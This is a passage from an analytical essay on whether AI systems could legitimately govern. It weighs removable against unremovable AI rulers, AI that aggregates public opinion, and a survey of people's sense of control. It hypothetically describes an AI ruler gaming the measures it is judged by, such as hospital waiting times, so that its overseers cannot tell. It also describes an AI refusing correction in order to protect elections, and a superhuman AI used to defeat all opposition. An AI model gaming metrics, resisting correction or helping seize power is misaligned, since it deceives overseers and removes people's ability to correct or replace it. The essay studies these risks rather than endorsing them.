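The unremovable AI does much better than the politicians on average. But it has a one-in-ten chance of being a bad ruler who never leaves, whereas a bad politician in this example lasts less than two terms on average. Letting the same voters, who judge poorly, replace one AI system with another removes that danger and slightly improves the average. If those voters decided by coin toss, the average would again be 90 per cent, but there would still be no permanent bad ruler.

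The example makes two assumptions in favour of removability that may not hold. Replacement systems built by the same people in the same way might share the first one's faults, in which case choosing between them would not help. And if the only alternative to the AI were politicians, voters would sooner or later throw out a good system after a drought, and the long-run figure would drop to 60 per cent. Someone who was very confident in the system, and not very worried by the worst case, could reasonably prefer an AI that voters could not remove. Someone who thought that a bad AI ruler might do irreparable harm would not accept a 10 per cent chance of one, and the evidence about voters could not settle their disagreement.

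It is also hard to know whether 90 per cent is the right figure. Rost calls the defence based on results the strongest case for AI government, but he replies that someone other than the AI has to be able to measure the results. If the public judged the system by hospital waiting times, a system that understood the statistics better than anyone in the health ministry could shorten the recorded waits without treating people sooner, and its overseers might not be able to tell. People also judge central banks on results, but they can usually check those results for themselves by looking at the price of bread.

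A benevolent system might not object to being removable. Rost allows that a capable AI could accept correction because it saw that people's trust helped it govern well. In that case, even people who were sure the system was benevolent could keep the power to dismiss it, and the only harm they should expect is from voters' mistakes. The less sure they were, the more they would need that power.

In debates about AI safety in 2026, some people have doubted that voters' power to remove their rulers could survive. They worry that whoever controls a superhuman AI could defeat any opposition, including the army and the legislature. Elections would then continue only as long as the controller allowed them, even if the system did exactly what its controller wanted and an elected government had built it. Slow progress in AI might prevent this, if control were spread among many people and no new system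 could overpower all the older ones together. The system itself might also prevent it by protecting elections and refusing any order to end them.

But a system that refused such orders would have to resist correction on that point, so nobody could repair a mistake in how its makers had defined an election. It might also keep today's form of democracy in place after people had thought of a better one, which gives anyone who thinks elections work badly a reason to worry.

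### An AI ruler that follows public opinion

An AI ruler could also be built to do what most people want. American state laws match the majority's view only about half the time. An AI that asked everyone what they thought, understood answers given in their own words and acted on them might match the majority's view far more often. Someone who values elections because they carry out the popular will might therefore have to prefer rule by AI.

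Isaac Asimov described an extreme version in his 1955 story "Franchise." A computer called Multivac chooses one citizen, interviews him briefly and decides who will run the country for the next year. Real systems are more modest. On platforms such as Polis, people write statements and rate one another's, and a program picks out statements that appeal to people who otherwise disagree. Newer systems use language models to summarize the group's opinions and predict how each person would rate the summary.

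Revel and Pénigaud (2025) argue in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* that such summaries should guide public decisions but not bind anyone. They hold that the collective will has no definite form apart from the method used to find it. Suppose 60 per cent of a country wants a large dam, nearly all of them in the north, while 45 per cent, spread evenly across the country, wants a smaller one. An ordinary poll would show that the people want the large dam. A program that looks for agreement between people who usually disagree might report that they want the smaller one. Neither result is a mistake, so whoever chooses the method has a good deal of power over the answer.

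Better measurement would not solve this. In the earlier example of 100 voters and three spending plans, each plan lost to another even though everyone's preferences were known exactly. An AI ruler would have to settle such cases by its own rule or one its designers had given it. Revel and Pénigaud think that people should keep questioning any account of what they want, and treat it as a guide rather than a fixed point. Elections regularly let them reject the government's account, even if votes express their policy views clumsily. People who could not remove an AI ruler could still tell it that it had misunderstood them, but it would decide whether they were right.

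### What people's sense of control can show

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in the working paper *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested how people in Britain react when AI does government work. Their 1,198 participants each read three short descriptions of public services, covering tax, welfare and bail, and the researchers chose at random which version each person read. In one version, officials did the work. In another, AI handled routine tasks and brought clear benefits. Three more versions described these benefits but also warned that the government would become dependent on AI, that people could not fully challenge the AI's decisions, or that nobody could see how the AI reached them.

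After each description, participants rated statements on a scale from 1 to 7, including "we are losing control over the important decisions of government." Higher scores in the table mean a stronger sense of lost control.

| Description | Sense of lost control (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| Officials do the work | 4.1 |
| AI, with benefits | 4.5 |
| AI, with benefits and a warning about dependence | 5.4 |
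| AI, with benefits and a warning that people cannot fully challenge decisions | 5.4 |
| AI, with benefits and a warning about hidden reasoning | 5.4 |

Trust in government rose from 3.2 to 3.7 when people read only about the benefits, but their sense of control fell. When people read any of the warnings, trust fell below its level for human officials. Between 66 and 71 per cent of those who read a warning wanted the state to use less AI.

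These are feelings about control, which can differ from actual control. Participants in every version lived in the same country with the same elections, so their power to remove the government had not changed. They felt less in control anyway, which suggests that they value being able to question an official as well as being able to vote. People could also feel more in control than they are. An AI ruler that answered every complaint politely within a minute might give its subjects a strong sense of control when they had none, and voters may likewise overestimate what their votes achieve.

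The large effect of the warnings is also less surprising because the researchers had just told people that decisions would be hard to reverse or challenge. The drop in reported control shows that people took the warning seriously, but not that it was true. They were also reacting to a few paragraphs about services that most of them had probably never used.

A survey cannot show whether a government is legitimate, since people might trust an AI ruler that had no right to rule, or feel powerless under an elected government that had that right.

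The survey is more useful as a guide to how people might come to accept an AI ruler. Wuttke and colleagues describe a pattern they call "failure by success," in which early gains in efficiency win support for more AI, and people notice what they have given up only later, when the state can no longer easily do without it. In an elected state, people who regretted this could vote for a party that promised to use less AI, although the promise might be hard to keep. Under an AI ruler that nobody could remove, they could only hope that its decisions matched what they wanted.
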